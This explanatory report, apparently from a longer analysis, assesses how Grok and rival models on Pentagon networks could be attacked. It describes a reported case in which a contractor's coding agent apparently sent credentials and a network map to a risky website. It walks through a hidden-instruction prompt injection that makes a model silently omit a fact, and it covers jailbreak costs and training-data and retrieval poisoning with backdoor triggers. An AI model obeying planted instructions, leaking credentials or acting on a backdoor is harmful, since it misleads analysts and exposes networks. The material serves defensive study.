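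The Pentagon is also bringing data together physically. It has turned Advana, its older analytics platform, into the War Data Platform, which Vincent describes as a new shared data foundation for military and office AI. Accenture Federal Services won a five-year contract to integrate it. In August, before the incident below became public, people familiar with the deal said they were uneasy about how the government had handled the award, according to DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026).

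### The Accenture contractor and the coding agent

On 29 October 2026, WIRED published a story, based on unnamed sources, about an AI agent on a Pentagon network. According to Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026), the agent was Claude, not Grok, and the events took place earlier that year.

*Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a contractor employed by the consulting firm Accenture connected a Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Several intelligence agencies use the system, which holds controlled unclassified information. This information is not secret, but officials must review it before any release. The system runs on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, which connects to the internet behind heavy security.

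The contractor gave the agent their own login credentials so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. This gave the agent administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls. It saved code into the system on the contractor's behalf. The agent also needed the internet for its work, and while online it appears to have sent the credentials, passwords and a map of the network to a third-party website.

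NIST had flagged the website, which WIRED did not name, as high risk because of a flaw that could let hackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials. Nobody has reported that the agencies' own files left the system, but the contractor's credentials for the Pentagon system apparently did. A source told WIRED it was unclear whether the website had kept them. Anyone who broke into the website could perhaps have logged in to the Pentagon system as the contractor.

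The agent ran for two months before anyone discovered it. It is not publicly known who noticed it or how. Federal contractors must report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, but WIRED's sources said that Accenture at first did not report this one to the government and that its staff did not treat it as serious or urgent. One source called it "100 percent a national security threat".

Accenture said the allegations had been "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. It did not say who had investigated. The Pentagon said it does not comment on the status of its networks. Anthropic pointed to its usage policy, which forbids bypassing security controls without authorisation. The Pentagon had already barred its staff from using Claude.

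The story relies on anonymous sources and Accenture denies it, so some of it may be wrong. But the sources gave specific details, and Accenture did not say publicly which were false. Contractors' incentives also make the account plausible. The founder of Hunter Strategy, a Washington IT consultancy, told WIRED that contractors are under pressure to deliver faster and more cheaply, and that they risk their contracts if they admit to an incident. Accenture holds nearly $605 million in Pentagon contracts.

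No evidence has emerged that hackers got into a classified network, but the case shows how they might try. 凤凰网 noted that developers test some tools on NIPRNet and then install them on the isolated networks that handle Secret and Top Secret material. An intruder with the leaked credentials could have hidden a back door in such a tool and waited for someone to install it on a classified network. Williams said that the government's automated code checks look for ordinary flaws and may miss a back door planted deliberately. Coding agents make checking harder because they produce code much faster than people do.

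Grok would have been just as dangerous with the same login. The case supports the general claim about access points. It also fits the hypothetical comparison above rather well, since a single agent with administrator access apparently did more damage than many people using a chatbot to edit memos.

### Do approved tools and AI defences make up for it?

The same story is good evidence for the Pentagon's argument that an approved tool is safer than whatever people bring in themselves. An official coding agent could have had limited credentials, a short list of permitted websites and someone reading its logs. By the earlier formula, ten unapproved routes, each with a 2% chance of a breach, carry an 18.3% chance of at least one breach. If one approved tool at 2% replaced all ten, the chance would fall to 2%. If it replaced only four, seven routes would remain and the chance would still fall to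 13.2%.

Replacing unofficial tools with an official one works only if people give up the old tools, and they won't if the new one can't do the job. GenAI.mil had been open since December 2025, yet the contractor used a personal account. An official who used the portal complained later in the year that it had no programming interface and no way to build agents. A Grok chat window would have had little appeal for someone who wanted software to write code and start servers. To compete with Claude Code, the Pentagon would have to approve a similarly powerful agent, which would create an official version of the kind of access point that did the damage here. That is probably still the better choice, provided the official agent is more restricted than the one it replaces.

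Approval also creates new use. The Pentagon's count of generative AI users has grown about twentyfold since early 2025. Some of the new users must have been quietly using ChatGPT already, but most probably were not. Foreign Policy in Focus cites research showing that people often disclose more to a conversational program than to another person or a questionnaire. The portal is much safer for those disclosures than a commercial website, but many of the new users would previously have disclosed nothing to either.

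AI also helps the people defending a network. Megas and colleagues say it can pick out real threats among many alerts, spot unusual behaviour by insiders and suggest what to do during an attack. According to Defense One, the Pentagon was evaluating Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, to find its own vulnerabilities while officially treating Anthropic as a security risk. Finding a flaw before an enemy does is a substantial benefit, and it could outweigh the risk of adding another access point.

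Attackers get similar help from AI. Small Wars Journal (2026) argued that Mythos marks a change from occasional break-ins to a continuous search for weaknesses in military networks. If so, the Pentagon needs AI for defence whatever it decides about chatbots. But a program that scans code for flaws can run in a separate environment, with access to the code and little else. Giving an intelligence analyst Grok to summarise reports doesn't fix the flaws the scanner finds.

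## Tricking a model: hidden instructions and rule-breaking requests

An analyst who asks Grok to summarise a report expects it to follow only her instructions and to treat any instructions in the report as text to summarise. Language models do not do this reliably.

A language model can follow instructions hidden in a document because all its text arrives in one long sequence. Software joins the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any attached documents, and the model works out its reply from the whole sequence, one word fragment at a time. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give some parts more authority than others. This makes the model much less likely to obey the wrong part, but doesn't rule it out. A language model has no separate channel for data. Well-written database software does, so it stores a command typed into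 the surname box as text instead of running it.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that, for this reason, developers may never fully solve the problem inside the model, according to the website SuperAlign. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that a full solution may never come, The Decoder reported. The security writer Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), calling prevention "impossible in the general case". A reader commented under the post that a model built differently might be able to prevent the attacks. That may be right, but the Pentagon is buying models built the current way.

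### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection and jailbreaks differ in who writes the text that tricks the model. In prompt injection, a third party writes it, as with the Google Docs file about horses, and the user is usually the victim. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model breaks its own rules, for instance by presenting a forbidden question as part of a story. Test reports often blur the two by calling hostile messages from the user "direct" prompt injection.

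Prompt injection is a greater threat to a classified network than jailbreaking. Anyone who wants to jailbreak Grok on JWICS needs a clearance and a login, and most of what a jailbreak unlocks would be of little use to them there. Public chatbots refuse many questions about weapons, for example, but military users can ask their colleagues. However, a jailbreak may reveal the contents of a restricted file if an administrator lets Grok open it and relies only on the system prompt to keep Grok from discussing it with certain users. Proper file permissions would prevent that.

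An attacker without a clearance can use injection by writing something that a cleared person later gives to the model. Hidden text also seems to work better than typed text. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed into the chat window but on 3.77% of those in outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The two tests used different attacks, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap is large.

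### An intercepted report, step by step

Suppose a foreign navy's port office writes a weekly report that covers fuel deliveries, a complaint about the canteen, and a supply ship that will leave on Thursday, a week early. As a precaution, the office adds a line in tiny white type to all its reports, instructing any AI that processes the text to leave ship departures out of its summary.

1. American intelligence intercepts the report and stores it on JWICS with several hundred others.
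2. An analyst asks the model for a short summary.
3. Software extracts the report's text and adds it to her request. The tiny white line becomes ordinary text like the rest.
4. The model treats the line as part of its instructions. It summarises the fuel and the canteen accurately and omits the ship.
5. The analyst checks the summary and finds nothing wrong, because every sentence in it is true.

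The analyst would have to open the original to notice the omission, and she asked for a summary to avoid reading it. The trick takes the navy almost no effort, so it could be worth trying even if it works only occasionally. But it can backfire, because an analyst who reads the raw text will see the line and learn exactly what the navy wanted to hide.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contestant's successful attack on an AI email assistant in a public contest. In the scenario, a user asked the assistant to check for urgent messages. A marketing email contained hidden instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant did both and gave the user a summary that looked normal.

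The harm grows with what the model can do. If the analyst's model can also query databases, the hidden line might make it search her other files and paste the results into a document that more people can open. If it can send messages, it might forward a draft to the wrong office or send a colleague a note that a report needs no further attention.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports tests of such attacks on legal tasks. With the most vulnerable models, hidden text made agents send confidential emails to the wrong recipient in up to 88.2% of cases and conceal a judge's documented conflict of interest in up to 87.5%. The conflict-of-interest attack resembles the missing supply ship example, since the agent had the fact and left it out.

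### SplxAI's tests of Grok 4

The AI security company SplxAI tested Grok 4 within days of its release in July 2025. SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025) describes more than 1,000 attack scenarios and a system prompt for a finance chatbot. The scores below are out of 100, and higher is better. "Business" measures whether the chatbot stuck to its job and its employer's policies.

| Model and setup | Security | Safety | Business |
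|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, no system prompt | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, no system prompt | 33.78 | 18.04 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4, basic system prompt | 90.74 | 98.81 | 86.18 |
| Grok 4, hardened system prompt | 93.60 | 100.00 | 98.20 |

Without a system prompt, more than 99% of SplxAI's injection attempts succeeded against Grok 4, which revealed restricted data and followed the attacker's instructions. This setup contained only messages from the user, so the attempts were closer to jailbreaks. It is also unclear what restricted data the model could have leaked without a system prompt. SplxAI compared Grok with OpenAI's GPT-4o only in this setup, so the test doesn't show that Grok was the weaker model in the form that companies deploy.

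SplxAI sells the tool that produced the hardened prompt, and its post invites readers to contact the sales team. The tool rewrites the prompt after each failure and retests it until the model resists the original attacks, so a good score on those attacks is less impressive. Even so, the hardened prompt added less than three points to the security score, whereas an ordinary system prompt had added about 90. This is somewhat reassuring for the Pentagon, because whoever runs a model can write its system prompt. But without a well-written prompt, Grok 4 evidently had very little resistance to attacks.

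### Newer versions of Grok and their rivals

xAI's own injection results got much worse in 2026, and then xAI stopped reporting them. In its November 2025 model card for Grok 4.1, xAI (2025) gave results from AgentDojo, a public suite that tests whether injected text can divert an agent from its task. Attacks succeeded 5% of the time with the model's reasoning mode on and 1% with it off. For the next version, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a rate of 33%, although user jailbreaks still succeeded in only 1% to 2% of cases.

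xAI does not explain the jump. It may have used harder attacks the second time. But the card also mentions that Grok 4.20 follows system prompts more closely than its predecessors and that, as a side effect, it is more vulnerable to system prompts that encourage misuse. A model that has become better at following instructions may well have become better at following planted ones.

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), from July, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, test jailbreaks but not injection. Grok 4.6 complied with 0.04% of standard jailbreaks, though with 3.9% on another public test, up from 1.5% for Grok 4.5. xAI markets both models as agents that can work through long tasks alone, so the missing test is the one a military buyer would most want to see. Google has done no better. A comparison of vendors' safety documents by the technology news site VentureBeat found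 no published injection test for Gemini 3.

The contest with the marketing email provides the best independent evidence on Grok. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, invited the public to attack 13 models, including Grok 4, and 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply gave no sign of it. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The Claude models were the most resistant, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models.

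That is a respectable result for Grok, but it concerns a model several versions old. The attackers also had an easier job than a real adversary would, because they could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off their extra filters and ran most of the models, including Grok 4, without reasoning. Anthropic proposed the contest and its models won, though the participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

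Two more benchmarks, *LivePI* (2026) and *INFUSE* (2026), help to place the rivals. The table gives the share of injection attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Conditions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, run by xAI | Agent tasks | Grok 4.1: 1% to 5%; Grok 4.20: 33% |
| Public contest, Dziemian and colleagues | Human attackers who see the whole conversation | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 8.5%; Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5% |
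| Gray Swan benchmark, reported by Schneier | Up to 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0%; Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |
| *LivePI* | Email, group chats, code repositories and other sources | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 29.6%; GPT-5.3-Codex: 27.2% |
| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* | Legal tasks | GPT-5.4: 58.1%; Gemini 3 Pro: 56.3%; Claude Opus 4.6: 9.5% |
| *INFUSE* | Agent tasks | GPT-5: 26.3%; GPT-5.4: 12.6%; Claude Haiku 4.5: 8.4% |

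Figures from different rows aren't comparable. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 12.6% of the time in one test and 58.1% in another, so the choice of attacks and tasks matters at least as much as the model. Grok 4.20's 33% could be mediocre or terrible compared with its rivals. A low figure can also result from a model's limited ability. In the legal tests, a small open model from OpenAI did better than GPT-5.4 because it lost track of long texts and missed the planted instructions.

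Comparisons within one test have problems too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that Gray Swan trained its automated attacker against Claude models, so its attacks may suit some targets better than others. This would be expected to put Claude at a disadvantage, but Claude models, which the Pentagon spent much of 2026 removing from its classified networks, still have the lowest rates wherever the table compares them with others. Their lead is therefore probably real.

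Grok does clearly worse on jailbreaks. The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and calculated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

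xAI reported that same month that Grok 4.5 gave in to only 0.73% of jailbreaks. Both findings can be true. xAI's figure is an average over many attacks, most of which fail, while FAR.AI priced the search for a single attack that nearly always works, and an attacker needs only one. The result tells a Pentagon buyer something about how carefully xAI builds its safeguards, but help with chemical weapons is not the main worry on SIPRNet.

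Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Cisco found that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of jailbreaks spread over several messages by almost 45 percentage points. Reasoning takes time, and Maven users reportedly like Grok for its speed. If the Pentagon gets that speed by turning reasoning off, it may be giving up much of the model's resistance to jailbreaks. But xAI's prompt injection results for Grok 4.1 were slightly worse with reasoning on, so the Pentagon would have to test the exact version and settings it uses.

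The claim that Grok is easier to jailbreak than its rivals is well supported. The public evidence on whether it is also more vulnerable to prompt injection, the more serious danger here, is mixed and mostly out of date.

### Filters, privileges and human approval

A filter is a second program that scans incoming text for hidden instructions or checks what the agent is about to do. In one case VentureBeat reported, filters cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%.

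Models are easier to trick when an attacker can keep trying. VentureBeat reported that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through the screen, attackers with 200 attempts got through 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either result.

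The formula for combining several routes into a network also applies to repeated attempts. A single attack on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time in the tests that Schneier reported. If 15 attempts were independent of each other, at least one would succeed about 38% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.031)^15 ≈ 0.38

The measured figure was 20%, probably because every attempt failed on some tasks while other tasks were easy. Repeated attempts still made the attacker more than six times as likely to succeed.

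Vendors also patch specific tricks, though not always quickly. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported in August that researchers could still make the public Grok leak users' chats, two months after xAI learned of the flaw. The programmer Simon Willison noted that in 2024 xAI had closed a set of injection reports as "Informational". A copy of Grok on a classified network would wait even longer for a fix.

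Separating privileges limits the damage when a trick works. The part of the system that reads untrusted documents cannot act, and the part that acts never sees the raw documents. A model without a tool for sending messages cannot send any, whatever instructions a document contains. Dziemian and colleagues recommend such designs because some attack templates worked on many models with only trivial changes. But an agent restricted this way can do fewer of the things people want agents for. The separation also would not protect the supply ship in the earlier example, since the model there only had to write a summary.

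Human approval means that a person must confirm an action before the agent takes it. This works only if the person sees the action itself, because the agent's description of it may be false. The contest results give a rough idea of how often this happens. When Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action, its reply also passed the judges' test of looking innocent about 53% of the time, compared with about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. A careful reader might therefore have noticed a problem, but could not be relied on to do so. People also tend to click "approve" without reading when they have to do it a hundred times a day.

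None of these defences works well when the model leaves out a fact, because there is no action to approve and no forbidden tool to withhold. Software can strip invisible text from documents entering the network, which would remove the navy's white line but not an instruction written as an ordinary sentence. Analysts can read the originals of the most important documents. They can also ask a second model, but this helps less than one might hope, because the contest attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that beat only weak models rarely worked on strong ones, so the second model should at least be a strong one.

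An adversary who can't steer a model with planted instructions may still be able to make it less useful. In *INFUSE*, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed few of the planted instructions, but its score on the tasks themselves fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when the instructions were present.

### "The users are cleared and the network is closed"

The obvious reply is that everyone on SIPRNet and JWICS has a clearance and no outsider can prompt the model. This almost settles the concern about jailbreaks, but how much it helps against injection depends on how the planted text gets in.

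Cleared insiders are the smallest part of the problem, because a malicious insider can steal files directly and hardly needs Grok's help. But he could still benefit from planting instructions in a shared document. Grok would then follow them on behalf of whichever colleague opened the document, perhaps with access the insider lacks, and the logs would show the colleague's name.

Intercepted and captured documents are a better route for a foreign government, but an uncertain one, because it can't choose which of its papers the Americans will obtain. It can practise its attacks on the public Grok for as long as it likes, but an attack that works once may not work again, even on the same model. When Gray Swan reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again. The military version of Grok probably has different instructions and filters, which should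 lower the odds further. But if xAI has fixed a flaw in the public Grok and nobody has updated the classified copy, an attacker who recorded the flaw may still be able to exploit it there.

Open-source intelligence is the easiest route. Analysts import news reports, social media posts and technical papers in bulk, and anyone can write those. The attacker doesn't need the Americans to steal anything, and can put the same hidden instruction in thousands of pages at almost no cost. Most of the pages will never reach a model on JWICS, and most of those that do will fail. If the success rate were 3%, say, that would be 3% of the documents that carry an attack, which are presumably a tiny share of everything the Pentagon collects.

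Intelligence services have always dealt with planted documents, and they train analysts to doubt their sources. That training helps against forgeries meant to fool an analyst, but an instruction written for the model can work without fooling her if she never reads the page it is on.

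## Poisoning what a model learns or looks up

An adversary can also corrupt a model's answers without giving it instructions, by poisoning the data it learns from or looks up. The foreign navy in the earlier example could leave out the hidden line and file a few false reports that the supply ship is in dry dock. If the model finds those reports when an analyst asks about the ship, it may well repeat them.

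Poisoned data can enter during pretraining, when a model first learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. It can enter during fine-tuning, when developers adapt the model to a particular job with a smaller set of examples. It can also enter through retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt.

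| Where the poison enters | Who could plant it | When | How long it lasts | Does cutting off the internet help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Anyone who can publish text that the developer collects | Long before delivery | Until the developer replaces the model, though further training may weaken it | Hardly, because the flaw arrives inside the model |
| Fine-tuning on military data | Insiders, contractors who prepare examples, or foreign sources whose text ends up in them | Before the adapted version goes into use | Until someone repeats the fine-tuning without the poison | It keeps outsiders away from the files, but not insiders or imported text |
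| Retrieval | Anyone who can get a document into the collection | At any time | Until someone removes the document | It blocks live web pages and posts, but not imported ones |

A model poisoned in training may have a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in the prompt. An adversary can't type the trigger into a model on JWICS, but could put it in a document that American intelligence is likely to collect. A better trigger for the adversary would be one that analysts will type themselves, such as the name of a class of submarine. As with prompt injection, the closed network makes it harder to steal data but does less to stop the model from misleading analysts.

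### How many documents does it take?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data. That would make large models hard to poison, because they learn from so much text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption.

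The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model learned from about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens.

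Models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it when their training data included 250 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack still worked on the largest model, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

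The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

The team used gibberish for the main experiment because they could measure it directly in a model that had only gone through pretraining. That choice limits what the Pentagon can conclude from the result. An analyst who receives a page of random words knows something is wrong. If the foreign navy stamped the trigger on its reports, the model would fail to summarise them and the analyst would have to read the originals, which the navy doesn't want. A backdoor that quietly left out ship departures would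 be much more useful to the navy, but planting it might take many more documents. Anthropic noted that earlier researchers had found complex behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code, harder to plant than gibberish.

It is also unclear whether the result holds for the largest models. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors from pretraining in models of up to 24 billion parameters, but these backdoors only made the model switch languages. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In their language-switching tests, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. However, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites Anthropic research in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove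 backdoors, although the researchers had not planted those backdoors during pretraining.

Anthropic argued that getting any document into a training set is harder for attackers than producing enough of them. This is probably true of amateurs, but Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could potentially manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of a widely used training set. That is more than a thousand times the share that poisoned the 13-billion-parameter model. A patient hostile intelligence service could presumably get 250 web pages into Grok's training data, so the size of that data is not much of a defence.

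### Fine-tuning on military data

In March 2026, The Decoder reported that the Pentagon was discussing a plan to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models on classified networks could read such data but not learn from it. The Pentagon planned to begin with unclassified data, and company staff would need clearances to see the classified material.

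The training data might include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. These can contain text that foreigners wrote, so an adversary might be able to influence what the model learns without an agent inside the Pentagon. Testing each batch of examples before using it is sensible, but it can miss harmful data because a batch that is harmless by itself can be harmful when mixed with others.

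In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a small open model, Qwen3-8B. They told one copy to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German, even when Michael asked the question. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the second copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

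Longer training on the poisoned lists alone didn't have this effect. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced German in at most 4% of answers. When the researchers kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned, the backdoor was strongest at 30% and disappeared at 100%.

Their explanation is that every poisoned example has two features, a list of numbers and the name Michael. Training on those examples alone links German mainly to the lists, so nothing happens when Michael asks an ordinary question. The clean examples have the lists without the German, which leaves Michael as the better explanation. A simplified formula gives the share *L* of the hidden trait that should appear when the trigger is present:

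L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here *n_p* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' values of 50 and 1,500, the formula gives about 3% for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises this to about 76%. If the added data is unrelated, *q* is 0 and the result stays at 3%. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% is not separate evidence for the explanation.

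The number lists work only if the model that writes them and the model that learns from them share the same starting point, so an adversary would probably need a close relative of Grok. But the researchers found a similar effect without a shared starting point. They trained Qwen on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asked for a bird and got a name that had gone out of use since 1838. Adding 20,000 examples with names still in use raised the share of answers to Michael in a 19th-century style from 8.1% to 71.9%, though the AI judge was lenient. In a more worrying test, the poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating the grading of its tasks, as its system prompt asked. Under that prompt, adding clean examples to the poison raised the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 6.7% to 15.7%.

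The models were small, and the researchers designed the poison themselves. Still, a military training set would naturally contain the kind of clean data the attack needs. If a contractor supplied poisoned reports that all mentioned one unit, other offices would supply thousands of similar reports that didn't mention it. Someone who tested the contractor's batch separately might find nothing wrong with it.

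### False documents in a searchable collection

Poisoning through retrieval is the easiest form to carry out and the one researchers have best demonstrated. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with the model. The planted text has to rank near the top of the search results for a particular question and then cause the model to give the attacker's answer. In the version of the PoisonedRAG attack that assumes no inside knowledge, the attacker makes the text rank highly by putting the expected question at the start.

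According to *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 90% to 97% of the time with five planted texts per question in a collection of millions. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a thesis on databases of building rules, cites a reproduction in which success declined as the collection grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand. These results can both be true because the outcome depends on how many good documents the system could retrieve for the same question instead. An obscure supply ship with only three reports would therefore be an easier target than a famous aircraft carrier with thousands.

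A single poisoned document can be enough to change a model's answer. In *RAGSentinel* (2026), Quan, Gao and colleagues gave three small open models ten documents per question, one of them poisoned. Without a defence, the models gave the attacker's wrong answer in 24% to 65% of cases. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), about 85% of prompts retrieved a single planted rule from a collection of about 60. That collection is far smaller than an intelligence archive, and a model may not obey a bad rule it retrieves, so the figure is weak evidence of the risk to such an archive.

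Planted material can also persist across queries and sessions, as *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out. Until somebody removes it, a forged report in a shared collection can mislead every analyst who asks about the ship, not just those who read the report itself. An analyst who sees only the model's answer may never learn which report it came from.

### Is Grok easier to poison than other models?

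The claim that Grok is unusually open to poisoning comes from the Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot*, published on 27 February 2026. The article attributes the claim to unnamed people who had "reviewed Grok in the government setting" and who said recent tests had shown the weakness. It doesn't give the version of Grok, the models the testers compared it with, the kind of poisoning or the success rates.

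The Journal defined poisoning as bad data that corrupts "the underlying data sets", which sounds like training data. Government testers probably did not measure that, because comparing models' resistance to poisoned pretraining data would require training copies of each model with the same bad data mixed in, and only the vendors could do so. The testers more likely did something like giving the finished models the same false documents and counting how often each repeated the falsehood, which anyone with access to the models can do.

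Particle.news' summary of other reporting, *Pentagon Clears Musk's Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, supports the same conclusion. It describes an assessment by the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, that found Grok easily influenced by biased data or outside meddling. This could simply mean that Grok relies too readily on what it reads. Wilkins, in *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk's Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed*, wrote that new information leads models to corrupt their original training data, but reading a false document doesn't change what a model learned in training.

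Training on posts from X could also explain the reported test results. Anthropic considers getting poisoned text into the training data an attacker's main obstacle, and an attacker who knows that xAI collects posts can do that by posting on X. If Grok were trained on such text, the poison would reach SIPRNet inside the model. This explanation is a guess for now, because other companies also train on websites that the public can edit, and no public evidence connects X posts to the test results.

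The Journal also reported that under the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office had declined to pursue Grok, partly because the sources of its training data were difficult to track. Poor records make poisoned data harder to find afterwards, but they don't make a model more likely to learn from it, so they can't explain the reported test results by themselves.

xAI reportedly told the White House that it had a separate government platform and was working on safety fixes. A separate platform could keep live X posts out of the model's searches. It would do nothing about poison from pretraining if it ran the same underlying model.

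The claim deserves some weight because it came from people who had reviewed Grok for government use. But without the version or the numbers, outsiders can't tell whether Grok was slightly or much worse than its rivals, or whether xAI has since fixed the problem. In March, Warren (2026) asked Hegseth what safeguards the Pentagon had against data poisoning and what testing it had done on Grok. For retrieval, the Pentagon could answer with little effort by testing each vendor's current model on the same planted documents, and it could publish the error rates without revealing secrets.

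### Screening, freezing and comparing

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. How much this helps depends on whether inspection can detect the poison.

Screening the data should catch crude poison, such as documents that end in hundreds of random tokens, but it is much less reliable against text that looks normal. Clarke and colleagues kept only correctly formatted lists of integers, and the poison still worked. *Factual Yet One-Sided* warns that common defences for retrieval look for factual errors, so they may miss true documents chosen to support one side. For example, the navy could publish ten accurate articles about the supply ship's engine trouble and none about its repair.

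Removing the trigger works well if the defender knows what it is. When Clarke and colleagues took the names out of all the examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine setups they tested. They also suggest removing or standardising templates and other marks of a document's source before mixing data, but they haven't tested this. Doing so would be awkward for intelligence reports, where the source is often one of the most useful facts.

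Filtering documents at retrieval has better evidence behind it. Quan and colleagues' filter uses a second model to measure how each document shifts that model's internal representation of the question, and discards documents whose effect differs from the majority's. This cut the attacks' success rate to 11% or less. But the filter also discards useful material. With no attack under way, it reduced Llama 3.1's accuracy on one set of questions from 76% to 61%. When four or more of the ten documents were poisoned, wrong answers outnumbered right ones. In intelligence work, the one report that disagrees with the others is sometimes the true one, and this kind of filter could discard it.

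Freezing a model so that it no longer changes prevents updates from introducing new poison. It doesn't remove poison already there, and it rules out further clean training that might weaken a backdoor. Freezing also doesn't protect the document collection, which has to keep changing to give the model information about this week's events.

Comparing versions of a model helps spot accidental changes in behaviour. A backdoor is harder to spot this way, because both versions will answer normally unless the test happens to contain the trigger. *BackFlush* (2026) describes a method that compares the internal numbers of saved versions and looks for unusual drift. The method treats poison from early in training as normal and misses backdoors that someone adds after the initial training. Comparison is most useful with a version known to be clean, which a customer who buys a finished Grok may not have.

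Defenders can also search a model for triggers. Microsoft has built a scanner that extracts text the model has memorised and looks for suspicious phrases in it. According to OffSeq's *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, the scanner needs the model's files and works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. A classified network has to hold a copy of those files, but xAI would still have to let Pentagon staff examine them.

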